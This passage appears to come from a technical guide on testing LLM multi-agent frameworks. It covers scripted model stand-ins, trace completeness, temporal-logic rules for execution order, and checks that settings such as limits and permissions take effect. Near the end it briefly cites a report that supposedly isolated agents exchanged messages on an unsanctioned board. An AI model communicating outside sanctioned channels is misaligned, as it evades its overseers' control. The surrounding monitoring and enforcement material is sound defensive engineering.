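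Recording every live run lets the tester replay a failure by feeding the same responses through the same code. Suppose the writer answers before the second searcher has reported. If the writer starts early again in the replay and the responses were valid, the routing code is the likely cause. If the failure disappears, timing or an unrecorded input, such as a clock or a database, may be the cause.

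### Where the framework meets the model

Zhang and colleagues traced 48 bugs to mismatches between a framework and a model or its provider. They attribute 25 to requests that violated a model's requirements, 19 to responses the framework could not parse or merge, and four to other causes, such as wrong information about a model's features. AutoGen accounted for 28 of the 48, which they think is likely due to the variety of model services it supports.

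In AutoGen-6116, the model misread the request. AutoGen sent several system messages, which are instructions that a developer gives a model separately from the user's request, and Gemini-2.0-Flash responded only to the last one. If one message tells a searcher to name its source and the next tells it to answer in one sentence, the searcher will return a single sentence without a source. The framework's format caused the problem, but the result looks like a model that follows instructions badly. Anthropic's models reject requests with several system messages, so the same request can cause an error with one provider and silently lose instructions with another. AutoGen's developers fixed the bug by merging the messages for models whose names begin with "gemini-".

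A scripted test can't find such a bug if the stand-in replaces AutoGen's model client, because the code that builds the provider's request never runs. A local server that imitates the provider does exercise that code, but it reveals the bug only if it applies the provider's real rules. Otherwise, it would accept all the system messages and the test would pass.

A team therefore needs a short live check for each combination of client and model it uses. For AutoGen-6116, the check could send two system messages with separate instructions and confirm that the response follows both. Zhang and colleagues identified a triggering setting for 251 bugs, and about 8% of them depended on a particular pairing of client and model. Testing each client with one model and each model with one client could miss these bugs.

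In LangChain-31511, the framework could not put a streamed response together. When a provider streams a response, it sends a tool call in fragments that the framework has to join. Qwen3's first fragment contained the tool's name, an identifier and the first half of the arguments. The second contained the other half but no name or identifier, and its position number differed from the first fragment's, so LangChain failed to join them. The fix added a rule for fragments without a name or identifier. A test of that rule should include two calls in one response, because a rule that works for one call could attach a fragment to the wrong call when there are two.

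These bugs suggest a minimum set of odd responses that every scripted model should be able to produce.

| Response | Example in the bridge team | What the test should check |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed arguments | A search request lacks its closing bracket | The framework reports an error to the model or the caller and does not silently drop the request |
| Split call | Later fragments contain only the rest of the arguments | The search runs once, with the complete arguments |
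| Empty output | A searcher returns neither text nor a tool call | The framework does not count this as a result and start the verifier |
| Two calls at once | A searcher requests two searches in one response | Both searches run, and each result carries the identifier of its own call |
| Refusal | The verifier declines to check a result | The framework does not treat the refusal as approval |

The first two rows correspond directly to recorded bugs. The fourth corresponds more loosely to the SmolAgents case described earlier, in which a manager that had to run two searches in parallel answered before it had both results. A useful variant therefore pairs a search with a final answer in the same response. Empty output and refusals belong in the set because a live model can produce them at any time.

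Each odd response needs two tests. In the first, the script follows it with a normal response, to check whether the run recovers. In the second, the script repeats the odd response indefinitely, to check whether the run eventually stops.

### What developers actually test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected the tests of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with such frameworks, then classified by hand a sample of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests.

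| Practice | Framework tests | Application tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a dependency with a stand-in | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| Checking which calls the code made to a stand-in | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Comparing the result with a saved snapshot | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Fixing a model setting such as temperature | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Using DeepEval, a library in which a model judges the output | 0.0% | 1.1% |

About 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests targeted tools, parsers and similar resources. Only about 5% of tests in either group targeted the model, and around 1% targeted prompts. According to the abstract, tools and workflows together account for over 70% of testing effort, but this does not match the detailed results for frameworks, where four categories that include tools and workflows add up to only 65% of the tests.

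The low share for models is reasonable, since developers can control ordinary code much more easily. Prompts are a bigger concern because a provider can update a model without warning, and a team without prompt tests may not notice that its prompts no longer work. Hasan and colleagues recommend keeping a set of prompts with known good results and running them against each new model version.

They also found that framework developers often checked the intermediate state of a workflow, while application developers concentrated on its final result. A test that checks only the final result could miss a run in which the agents acted in the wrong order but still reached the right answer. The sample is limited to open-source Python projects with conventionally named test files, and ten repositories supplied about 70% of the application tests.

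These figures show what the tests are meant to check. To measure what the tests actually exercise, Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points that depend on model output and checked whether the existing tests covered every possible outcome. The tests did so for 38% of the decisions about tool calls but only 14% of those about orchestration, and they never ran 63% of the orchestration decisions. Xiong and colleagues also inserted small artificial errors into the code that depends on model output, and the existing tests caught 34% of them on average.

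Part of this gap is avoidable. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which has a language model write tests and gives the model the rules that stand-ins have to follow. The generated tests exposed 122 bugs in current versions of the ten systems, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. Of 250 older bugs, HarnessTester found 43 and the best general-purpose test generator found two. Because HarnessTester missed most of the older bugs, a team still needs to write its own tests for the failures it most wants to avoid.

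### Checking that the trace is complete

An incomplete trace can prevent a diagnosis, as in AutoGen-6531, where the log left out the available tools. If a searcher reports a date without searching, either the model had the search tool and didn't use it, which is a task-level failure, or the framework never offered the tool, which is a fault in the code. The log looks the same in both cases.

To support such a diagnosis, each event in a trace needs at least the following fields, along with its result.

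| Field | What it allows a tester to check |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | Whether an event is missing or appears twice |
| Parent event | Which response led to this search, message or model call |
| Agent | Which agent acted |
| Inputs | The exact messages and tools that the agent's model received |
| Effective settings | The model, temperature and limits that applied, which may differ from those the user requested |
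| Start and end time | Which steps overlapped and which finished first |

The parent event matters even when every event has a timestamp. If agents run on different machines, their clocks may differ, and the timestamps can put two events in the wrong order.

A complete list of fields is of little use if whole events are missing. The trace alone can't reveal missing events, so the tester needs a second record that the framework does not produce. In a scripted run, the stand-ins can keep this record. For a run of the bridge team without repairs, it should show seven calls to the scripted model and two to the search tool, and the trace should contain the same numbers. The scripted model can also put a unique identifier in each response, which should appear exactly once among the model responses in the trace. Checking identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because a missing event and a duplicate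 would leave the total unchanged.

Counting would not have caught AutoGen-6531, where the event was present but its content was incomplete, so the test also has to compare the content of each request, including the tools, with what the trace recorded. In a live run, a small proxy server between the framework and the provider can keep the second record. If the client software automatically retries failed calls, the proxy may record more requests than the trace contains, so the team has to decide whether retries should appear in the trace.

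Testers should repeat the comparison on a run that ends in an error, because a program that stops abruptly can lose events it has not yet written. They should also check traces that the framework has saved and reloaded, because the LangChain bug removed tool call details from the stored chat history and the maintainers recommended moving to LangGraph's newer memory features instead of fixing it.

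### Recording runs with llmmas-otel

A team whose framework produces poor traces can add its own tracing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that works with different agent frameworks. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each operation is represented as a "span", which can contain other spans.

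A developer first marks the places in the existing code where a task, a phase of work or an agent's turn begins, and where agents exchange messages or call tools and models. The tool then records a span for each. In the bridge example, the span for the whole run would contain a span for the search phase, which would contain each searcher's turn, its model calls and its search. Message spans record the sender, the receiver and an identifier, so a tester can match each message sent with its receipt.

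The developer runs the task once as a baseline and can then repeat it with a deliberate fault, such as a delayed message. Both runs use the same kinds of span, which makes them easier to compare.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried this on a two-agent demonstration and on ChatDev, using 30 programming tasks and running each task five times per condition. They delayed either one model call or one message by a second, then divided the extra running time by the delay. In the demonstration, the average ratio was 1.05 for the model call and 1.30 for the message. In ChatDev, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, which would mean that a one-second delay made a run almost a minute longer.

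They interpret the ChatDev figures as a small delay spreading through later steps, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the effect. ChatDev makes many model calls, and a run that happens to need a few extra calls can easily take a minute longer. The medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6, so a few very long runs probably raised the averages. The paper does not report how much the undelayed runs varied. The experiment shows that the tool can record a real multi-agent system, but it is weak evidence about how delays spread.

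The recorded fields also leave gaps. The main fields for a model call are the provider, the model's name, a request identifier and, optionally, a preview and a hash of the input. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and comparing two hashes can show that the inputs differ but not how. The fields do not include the tools offered to the model or settings such as temperature, so a team would have to add them to diagnose a case like AutoGen-6531. The tool records only the places that a developer has marked, so its traces need the same independent count as a framework's own. It does not yet compare two runs automatically, so testers have to look for the differences themselves or write their own checks.

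## Testing the order of execution

A complete trace shows what happened in a run, but a tester still has to decide whether the steps came in an acceptable order. Zhang and colleagues list four ways the order can go wrong. The table applies each one to the bridge team and pairs it with a matching bug from their study.

| Form | In the bridge team | Recorded bug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The verifier starts with only one result | CrewAI-1463 |
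| Early exit | The run ends before both searchers have reported | AutoGen-6710, SmolAgents-1481 |
| Unexpected continuation | The planner keeps planning and never assigns a search | SmolAgents-1097 |
| Missing call | The planner tries to assign a search, but no searcher starts | SmolAgents-606 |

### How the order goes wrong

AutoGen lets a developer describe a team as a graph, in which arrows show who may run after whom. According to Microsoft's documentation, *GraphFlow (Workflows)*, a run begins with every agent that has no incoming arrow and ends when no agents are left to run. AutoGen decided when an agent was ready by counting down its incoming arrows. *Add activation group for workflow with multiple cycles* (ZenWayne, 2025), the fix for AutoGen-6710, explains that this count included arrows that loop back from later agents.

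In the bridge team, each searcher has one incoming arrow from the planner and one from the verifier, which may send a result back. When the planner finishes, each searcher's count of pending arrows falls from two to one. It can't fall to zero, because the verifier can't run before the searchers do. No agent is ready, so the framework treats the run as complete. The fix divides an agent's incoming arrows into groups with separate counts, so that a loop-back arrow no longer prevents the agent from starting the first time.

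The bug CrewAI-1463 involved a workflow with several starting points. According to CrewAI's documentation, a workflow can have more than one start method, and all those whose conditions hold will run, often in parallel. Zhang and colleagues report that the framework failed to track some of the paths in such a workflow. The bug report's title mentions a step that waits for several others. If the framework loses track of one of those, the waiting step may start too soon or never start.

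In SmolAgents-1481, the manager answered before it had collected the results of two parallel searches. In SmolAgents, calling the function final_answer ends the run. The bug report's title describes the final answer as "too greedy" in parallel calls, which suggests that the framework accepted it before the other calls had finished. In *How can I execute all generated code even when final_answer is called*, a user describes a related problem in which a model sometimes put final_answer in the middle of its code, so the rest of the code didn't run. Telling the model not to do this did not work reliably. Zhang and colleagues file SmolAgents-1481 under unexpected output, so their count of 20 sequence bugs probably leaves out some bugs that an order test could catch.

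In SmolAgents-1097, the framework stored a finished plan as a message from the model itself, with no new instruction after it. Some models responded by planning further instead of executing the plan. The developers added a user message with an instruction to execute it.

The call was missing in SmolAgents-606 because the prompt described earlier gave the wrong name for the delegation argument. If delegation fails, the manager may still answer from its training data, so the run can end normally without any work from the team.

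### Writing the intended order as rules

A tester can write the intended order as a set of rules and check each trace against them. Temporal logic provides a compact notation for such rules. G means "at every event", F means "now or at some later event", and P means "at some earlier event". Here P excludes the current event, although some authors include it. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

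| Rule | In words | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence | The verifier starts only after both searchers have ended | G(verify → (P end₁ ∧ P end₂)) |
| Exactly once | The writer answers, and does not answer again | F answer ∧ G(answer → ¬P answer) |
| Eventually | An assignment to searcher 1 leads to a result | G(assign₁ → F end₁) |
| Never after | No search starts after the answer | G(search → ¬P answer) |
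| At most N | The team never sends more than 12 messages | G(messages ≤ 12) |

In the last rule, "messages" is a counter that the checker keeps. Pure temporal logic has no numbers, so expressing the same limit would require a formula with 13 nested message events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, similarly notes that rates over a moving window need a language with arithmetic.

A checker reads the trace one event at a time and stores only what each rule needs. For the precedence rule, it stores two yes-or-no values, which record whether each searcher has finished. Suppose the trace is start₁, start₂, end₁, verify, answer, end₂. At "verify", the checker has read end₁ but not end₂, so it reports a violation at the fourth event. The run satisfies the "exactly once", "eventually" and "never after" rules, since the writer answered once, both searches ended and no search started late.

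Some violations can't be confirmed until the run ends. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a rule language that can check either a finished trace or each tool call before it runs. It leaves "eventually" rules to the end, because a missing event might still occur. A tester who needs an earlier verdict can set a deadline, such as "within five steps". The trace should also explicitly record the end of the run, so that the checker can distinguish a finished run from one that is still waiting.

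Similar notation can mean different things in different tools. In standard temporal logic, G(a → F b) allows a to happen twice before b. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses "a -> F b" for a rule that forbids this. One of its example policies requires approval to follow deployment, so it would accept an approval that came too late. A team that wants approval before deployment needs a precedence rule. Before relying on a rule, a tester should run it on a trace that it ought to reject.

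### Six correct orders and one rule

Each searcher in the bridge team produces a start event and an end event. Each searcher's start must come before its end, but the two searches can overlap in any way, which gives six correct orders.

| Searcher 1 starts first | Searcher 2 starts first |
|---|---|
| start₁, end₁, start₂, end₂ | start₂, end₂, start₁, end₁ |
| start₁, start₂, end₁, end₂ | start₂, start₁, end₂, end₁ |
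| start₁, start₂, end₂, end₁ | start₂, start₁, end₁, end₂ |

A test that expects one fixed order would reject the other five correct ones. Such a test may pass on a developer's computer for weeks and then fail because one search took slightly longer. The precedence rule accepts all six orders and still detects when the verifier runs too early and the answer therefore comes too early. The number of correct orders grows quickly with the number of parallel searchers, to 90 for three and 2,520 for four.

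A fixed list of expected steps works when only one order is correct. CrewAI's own test of a simple two-step workflow records the steps in a list and compares it with the expected order.

The precedence rule is too weak for runs with repairs. If the verifier rejects the first result and then starts again before searcher 1 has replied, the old end₁ still satisfies the rule. The tester can fix this with the operator S, for "since":

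G(verify → ((¬reject₁ S end₁) ∧ (¬reject₂ S end₂)))

This rule requires that each searcher has ended and that the verifier has not rejected its result since then. It allows the first check and any check that follows a completed repair.

If the planner may create any number of searches, the rule has to apply to each one separately. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule of this kind, in which an irreversible action on any object requires an earlier approval for that same object. The rule must compare identifiers explicitly, as *MENTOR* (2026) points out for its own rule language. Otherwise, two results for one bridge could satisfy a rule meant to require one result for each bridge.

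### When the log's order is misleading

An agent can act only on messages that have reached it. Suppose searcher 2 ends before the verifier starts, but its result arrives after the verifier starts. The precedence rule passes because the search ended before the verifier started, even though the verifier had only one result. When messages can be delayed, the rule should check when the verifier receives each result instead of when each searcher ends.

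The opposite mistake is also possible. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of agents that reviews code changes. A testing agent reports that a change has passed, and a second agent, the committer, prepares to merge it. The testing agent then reports a failure, but the committer decides before that report arrives. A monitor that ordered events by sending time would block the merge, but the committer's own rule allows it because the committer has received only the first report.

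Both judgements can be useful. If the tester wants to know whether the committer's routing code works, the run should pass, because the code responded correctly to the messages it had received. If the tester wants to know whether the team can merge faulty code, the run has exposed a weakness, and the designer may want the committer to wait for a final report.

Bollig uses vector clocks to determine what an agent could have known. Each agent records the number of the latest event it knows about from every other agent and sends these numbers with its messages. The receiver keeps the higher number for each agent. Bollig proves that a monitor built this way gives the same verdict as the formal definition of the rule, and checks the core of the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof does not cover all the executable code, and it can't show that the rule is the right one.

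### Tests for termination, loops, branches and joins

Tests of the message limit should cover both sides of the boundary. If the scripted verifier rejects three times and then approves, the answer should be the twelfth message. A limit that is one too low would stop the run at message 11 and lose the answer. If the verifier rejects a fourth time, the run reaches the limit before the answer, so the "exactly once" rule would fail even though the framework worked correctly.

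The designer must therefore decide what the user receives when a run reaches its limit. If the software should report that it stopped, the requirement becomes F(answer ∨ limit_notice), where ∨ means "or". The notice must also be exempt from the message count, because it would otherwise exceed the limit as message 13.

A test for early exit should check that no assignment is still open when the run ends. A status of "complete" is not enough, because in AutoGen-6710 the framework ended the run normally after finding no agent to start. The section on shared state covers how leftover state from an earlier run can also cause an early exit.

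Loops need to be tested together as well as alone. In the bridge team, the verifier belongs to two loops, one with each searcher. Four scripts cover the basic cases: the verifier rejects neither result, only the first, only the second, or both. When AutoGen's developers fixed AutoGen-6710, a bug that a tester could easily have missed by trying only one simple loop, they added tests for an agent that loops back to itself and for several loops in one workflow.

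At a branch, the test should check that the right agent ran and that the others did not. In *Autogen :Why is my first node in GraphFlow called twice?*, a user reports that the first agent produced both "ok" and "error", so both branches ran. The cause is unclear from the report, but a rule that allows one verdict per check would have caught the failure. If a condition searches the model's text for "approved", it will also match "not approved" and send a rejected result to the writer. The scripts should include a response that fits both branches and one that fits neither.

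A join is a step with several incoming arrows, such as the verifier. Frameworks differ in whether a join waits for all of them. According to one version of the Strands Agents documentation, that framework runs a step as soon as any one of its dependencies is complete. If a developer set up the bridge team as a graph and relied on that default, the verifier would start after the first result. The framework would be working as documented, so this would be an application-level bug.

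To test the join, the tester can have the scripted model hold back searcher 2's response, let searcher 1 finish, and check that the verifier has not started. The test then releases that response, and the verifier should start exactly once. Repeating the test with the searchers swapped covers both finishing orders without relying on chance.

If a join is meant to react to any one result, the test must also specify how many times the join should run, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it passed. A CrewAI user reports in *or_ only executes once for multiple methods in Flow conditional logic* that a step listening to two methods ran only once, although the documentation seemed to indicate that it would run twice.

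### Checking the graph before a run

Traces cover only the paths that a run took. When a framework stores the workflow as a graph, a tool can examine every path in advance without calling a model. Agentproof extracts such graphs from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK. It looks for steps with no way out, exits that no path reaches, and loops that can never reach an exit. It also uses a basic form of model checking, which combines the graph with the order rules and searches for any path that breaks a rule.

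Xavier and colleagues tried it on 18 small workflows they had written, some with deliberate defects. The tool found structural defects in five of them, including an email workflow with a dead end and a brainstorming team that could never stop. They also generated ten random traces per workflow and checked them against 15 rules. Searching the graph revealed every violation of the forbidden-tool and follow-up rules that the traces had shown, plus one the traces had missed, on a path where no human reviewed a drafted email. The workflows are too few and too artificial to show how common such defects are, but the extra violation is a good reason to add a graph check to trace checks.

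A graph check can raise false alarms because it treats every branch as possible, even those that the conditions rule out. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The check also relies on the framework running the graph as drawn, so it would have missed AutoGen-6710, a fault in AutoGen's counting that stopped a correct workflow.

The graph also cannot show whether a loop will end in practice. The bridge team passes the check because the verifier can approve a result, but if the verifier always rejected, the team would still loop until it reached the message limit.

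Built-in checks can be faulty too. AutoGen has a function that checks whether loops have an exit condition. *Fix GraphFlow cycle detection to properly clean up recursion state*, a correction by GitHub's coding agent (Copilot, 2025), reports that the function stopped as soon as it found one valid loop and left behind data that could distort its check of the rest of the graph. Testers should therefore try such a function on a graph that has one loop with an exit condition and one without.

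### How much order to require

Developers use autonomous orchestration so that agents can choose their own steps, so order rules may seem to defeat its purpose. According to Microsoft, the central orchestrator of a group chat in its Agent Framework may use a prompt to select the next speaker. Strands Agents' *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern* describes a tool that lets an agent build the workflow graph itself during the run. Testers could not write down the correct sequence for such systems in advance.

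A tester can write down the rules that every acceptable sequence must follow. A rule is justified if breaking it would cause harm that the tester can name, such as a step running without its input, an irreversible action taken without approval, or unlimited spending. The agents should be free to decide everything else about the order.

| Required in the bridge team | Reason | Left to the agents |
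|---|---|---|
| The verifier has both results before it starts | It can't check a result it does not have | Which searcher finishes first |
| The writer answers only after approval | The user expects a checked answer | How the writer words the answer |
| At most 12 messages | Cost | Which results need a repair |
| No search after the answer | Its result could not help the user | How many searches each searcher makes before it reports |

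If a task needs many rules about order, a fixed workflow may be the better design. Microsoft recommends AutoGen's graphs when a team needs strict control over order, and a simpler group conversation otherwise.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* also notes that a specification written for deterministic components has to be reinterpreted when each agent's output is a random sample. Trace checks still work, because a rule gives a definite result for each trace and the tester can report the share of runs that comply. In a live run, a violation may come from a model's decision, so the developer should enforce essential rules in code instead of relying on the prompt.

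Elkoussy and Perez found that models can answer correctly without following the prescribed order of steps. They gave seven models tasks with prescribed procedures and simple arithmetic tools, and ran each model 360 times without enforcing the procedures. Every model did worst on checks of the overall sequence, with pass rates from 11% to 69%, compared with 86% to 98% for checks on the number of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks.

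A test of final answers would have missed nearly all of those violations, but it is less clear how many mattered. Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules for each task from a single correct trace, and they think many violations came from models making calls in parallel when they should have made them one after another. Some of these changes may have been harmless. The tasks also used one agent at a time and artificial tools, so the rates do not transfer to a team like the one in the bridge example.

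Overly strict rules produce false alarms, which developers may learn to ignore. Such rules do more harm when they also block actions during a run. Elkoussy and Perez compared a mild form of enforcement, which blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the model insisted, with a stricter form that ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The mild form raised the average compliance score of five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, rose from 0.60 to 0.87 under the mild form but fell to 0.53 under the stricter one, because the model can't correct its mistakes when a run ends early. Stopping halfway through a real transaction could also leave data in an inconsistent state.

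*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that whenever its system ends a run safely, that run has complied with the specification. The rules in the specification still have to be chosen well, because the system will enforce any mistakes they contain.

A run in which almost nothing happened can pass rules that are too loose. If no searcher starts, as in the AutoGen-6710 example, the verifier never starts too early, no search follows the answer, and the team stays well below 12 messages. Only rules that require something to happen, such as "the writer eventually answers", will fail. Every conditional rule therefore needs a second rule that requires its condition to occur in at least one test.

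Testers can check their rules before using them by running them on a small set of traces with known verdicts. For the bridge team, the set should include the six correct orders and a run with a repair, all of which must pass. The tester can then copy a correct trace and delete the second search, move the verifier forward, duplicate the answer or add a thirteenth message. Each altered trace should break the rule written for that mistake. If it doesn't, that rule is too loose, and any rule that rejects a correct trace is too strict.

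## Testing that settings take effect

A run can follow every rule about order and still use the wrong model, lack its timeout or give an agent a tool it should not have. Zhang and colleagues recorded 14 ignored settings: five in LangChain and LangGraph together, four in CrewAI, three in AutoGen and two in SmolAgents.

### How a setting gets lost

The framework usually stores a setting's value, builds a request from it and hands the request to a client library, which sends it to the component that should apply the setting. The value can disappear at any of these steps.

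Ten of the 409 bugs came from missing parameter forwarding, in which an optional value never reaches the code that should use it because one function doesn't pass it on or the next has no parameter to receive it. Because the value is optional, the code can use its default and the run continues. Zhang and colleagues classify symptoms and causes separately and do not report how many of the 14 ignored settings had this cause.

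The ignored GPU setting described earlier, LangChain-32059, was num_gpu in LangChain's OllamaEmbeddings class, which turns text into lists of numbers using a model run by the program Ollama. An older version of the class shows how a setting can be lost, although it may not contain the defect behind this report. Its synchronous call, which waits for the result, sends Ollama the model's name, the text and 13 options, including num_gpu. Its asynchronous call, which lets other work continue in the meantime, sends only the name and the text. A later version sends the options with both calls. Agents that work in parallel often rely on asynchronous calls, so a tester has to check the call that the system uses.

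A default can also take the place of the user's choice. In CrewAI-2647, the authentication error described earlier, the users' chosen model did not apply to planning, which had its own model setting that defaulted to gpt-4o-mini. Zhang and colleagues class this as a documentation fault. The users' setting covered less than they assumed, but the framework did not ignore it. In *Hierarchical Crews. Manager Agent requires OpenAI*, a CrewAI user describes the same problem. The user had chosen a Llama model for the agents and the manager, but the log showed a call to gpt-4o-mini. Setting a separate option, planning_llm, solved it. *CrewAI Support Request* (2025) reports a similar case, in which CrewAI required an OpenAI key while creating agents that all had a Google model.

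These users noticed the problem because they had no OpenAI key. If a key had been present, the run would probably have continued. The planner receives all the crew's information, so that information would have gone to a provider the users had not chosen.

CrewAI's *Planning* warned that planning used gpt-4o-mini by default, but a newer version of the documentation names gpt-6-luna. A test that fails only on calls to gpt-4o-mini would therefore pass after an upgrade even if the unwanted calls continued. A safer test lists the models the team has approved and fails if the system calls any other.

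Sometimes a provider does not support a setting and the framework drops it. CodSpeed's *fix(ollama): pop unsupported 'strict' argument in `ChatOllama`* lists a change to LangChain that removes the "strict" argument from requests to Ollama. With some other providers, this argument makes tool calls follow a declared format exactly. Removing it avoids an error, but a user who switches from one of those providers to Ollama loses that guarantee. CrewAI has a similar fallback for agents that plan their own work. If the planning model does not support function calling, the agent uses its standard loop, and the limits on individual planned steps have no effect.

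Finally, a setting may not reach a sub-agent. If a searcher in the bridge team starts a helper, the helper may use the framework's defaults instead of the team's model, tool permissions and budget. In one LangGraph bug, a nested workflow could not read its parent's context, a kind of loss the next section covers. Tests should therefore inspect the helper's requests as well as the searcher's.

### Settings and instructions

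When an agent does not follow its role prompt, it can look as if the framework ignored a setting. For example, a searcher told to name its source might return a date without one. If the instruction is missing from the request that reached the model, the framework lost it. If the instruction is there, this is usually a task-level failure. AutoGen-6116 falls between the two because the system messages reached Gemini in a format that it misinterpreted.

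MAS-FIRE, a fault-injection framework described in a later section, uses the term "configuration fault" for a badly written role, which can add to the confusion. In that case the text reaches the model but is itself faulty.

Some settings only add an instruction to a prompt. CrewAI inserts max_steps, the intended limit on the length of an agent's plan, into the planner's prompt but does not enforce it on the plan that comes back. A plan with 25 steps under a limit of 20 therefore doesn't show that the setting was lost. However, if a developer writes a custom planning prompt without the max_steps placeholder, the planner receives no limit. A test of this setting should check that the number appears in the prompt. A team that needs a guaranteed maximum has to enforce it in code.

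### Testing a setting by its effect

The tester first lists every setting the team relies on, including those left at their defaults. For each setting, the tester names an effect visible outside the framework and predicts how changing the value will change that effect. The tester then runs the same script with the original value and the changed one, and compares the results with the prediction.

The tester can check the message limit by reusing the script in which the verifier never approves, with every rejection going to the first searcher. With a limit of 12, the run should stop at the twelfth message. With a limit of 5, it should stop after the first rejection, before the searcher replies. The test should count messages independently, because the framework's own counter may be faulty. It also needs its own higher limit, such as 30 messages, so that it fails instead of running forever if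 the framework ignores the configured limit.

The test needs more than one value because a framework that ignored the user's number and always stopped at a built-in limit of 12 would pass the first run and fail only the second. Using an odd number for the second limit would also catch a framework that checked the limit only after each complete round of rejection and reply. Such a framework would stop correctly at 12, but with a limit of 5 it would stop at 6. A third run with a limit of 20 would show whether some other cap stops the team earlier.

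Test values should also differ from the default. CrewAI allows an agent three full replans by default. If a test sets the maximum to three and the agent replans three times, the setting may still have been ignored.

The tester also has to know what a limit counts. In a forum post titled *LiteLLM*, a CrewAI user reports that a crew kept repeating a call with an invalid API key even though max_iter was 3. The cause is unclear, but a limit on an agent's iterations might not count failed calls to the model. To test for this, the tester can make the scripted model return an authentication error on every call and check that the run stops.

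Testers should base their predictions on what a setting is documented to do. CrewAI checks the time limit for a planned step only before each model call and does not interrupt a running call. If the limit is 10 seconds and the scripted model takes 60 seconds to respond, the step should last about 60 seconds. A tester who expected it to stop at 10 seconds would report a bug that does not exist, although the team may decide that it needs a stricter limit. CrewAI also does not mark the step as failed when time runs out, so a test that checks only for failed steps would miss the timeout.

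Features that a user switches on need the same kind of test. If an error occurs while a CrewAI agent is planning, the framework logs the error and runs the task without a plan. The run may then end normally, as if the user had never switched planning on. The test should check that the planner received a request and that the agent worked through the steps the planner returned.

Tests should also cover unset and invalid values. If max_attempts is unset in CrewAI, an agent can keep refining its plan until the planner marks the plan as ready, so the number of model calls has no fixed limit. Zhu and colleagues found that misconfiguration was the most common cause of bugs in their sample. They recommend deliberately altering configurations and checking that the framework gives a useful diagnosis and fails gracefully. A tester could set the message limit to zero, a negative number and the word "twelve".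 If the framework accepts the word but silently uses its default limit, it has ignored the setting.

### Why reading back the value proves nothing

Setting a value and reading it back from the framework is quicker, but it shows only that the framework accepted the setting. In the older OllamaEmbeddings class, for example, a test that sets num_gpu to 4 will read back 4, even though the asynchronous call never sends it. The class rejects unknown names, so the test would catch a misspelling such as "num_gpus", but not a correctly spelled setting that has no effect.

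The closer the tester looks to the component that should obey the setting, the more the result shows.

| Where the tester looks | What it can show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's stored value | The framework accepted the number | The framework may never send it |
| The request that reaches a stand-in for Ollama | This call sends the number | Ollama may not act on it, and other calls may omit it |
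| GPU activity during a live run | The computation uses the GPUs | Other calls may still omit the setting |

According to Supermodel Tools' *test_embed_documents_passes_options()*, LangChain has a unit test that checks that the synchronous call passes the options, including num_gpu, in its request. The test uses a stand-in for the Ollama client. The older class would probably have passed this test, because it lost the options only in the asynchronous call. A team that uses both calls needs a test for each, and at least one live run in which someone watches the GPUs.

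For some settings, checking the request sent to the model is a better test than observing the final effect. For example, a tester can't tell from a few live answers whether the model received the right temperature, but a stand-in for the model can check the value in every request.

### Testing the most harmful settings first

A large system may have hundreds of settings, many of which could fail without doing much damage. Tests should cover spending limits, tool permissions, approval steps and isolation first, because a system that ignores them can cause irreversible losses.

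| Setting | Possible harm if ignored | Test by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Costs keep rising while agents repeat their work | The stand-in reports a high cost for every call, and no new call starts once the total reaches the limit |
| Tool permissions | An agent deletes data it should only read | A scripted agent requests a forbidden tool, and the tool's own log stays empty |
| Approval step | A payment goes out without anyone's consent | The scripted approver refuses in one run and stays silent in another, and no payment happens in either |
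| Isolation | One agent reads another's private data or influences its work | One agent's private files contain a unique phrase, and a second agent scripted to search for it never obtains it |

The order in which to test the settings in this group depends on the system. If the system ignores a spending limit, the provider's own cap on the account may limit the loss, whereas a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The choice of model provider comes next if the team handles confidential data. An ignored GPU setting mostly wastes time.

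To test a permission, the script should include a request for a forbidden tool and check that the framework refuses it. Checking that the tool is missing from the list the model receives is not enough, because a model may still name a tool it saw earlier in the conversation.

The tests of permissions, approval and isolation pass when an action doesn't happen, so they would also pass if the tool were broken. The tester should repeat each one with the permission granted, with the approver's consent, or with a folder that both agents may read. The action should then succeed. If it doesn't, the earlier pass isn't evidence that the setting works.

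Spending limits also need a test with parallel agents. Suppose the limit is $1, each call costs $0.40 and the team has already spent $0.60, which leaves enough for exactly one more call. If both searchers check the budget before the framework has recorded the cost of either call, both calls start and the total reaches $1.40. A test that runs one searcher at a time would not reveal this.

Isolation is especially hard to judge from configuration alone, so tests should check whether agents can actually reach one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

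### Which settings, inputs and operations trigger bugs

Settings also matter because a particular value can expose a fault elsewhere in the framework. Zhang and colleagues analysed the triggers of 273 bugs whose reports contained reproduction code or described the configuration. A bug could have several triggers, so the groups in the table overlap. The last column shows percentages of each group.

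| Kind of trigger | Bugs | Most common examples in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | 251 (92%) | Model settings (35%), tools (25%), agents (15%), teams (12%) |
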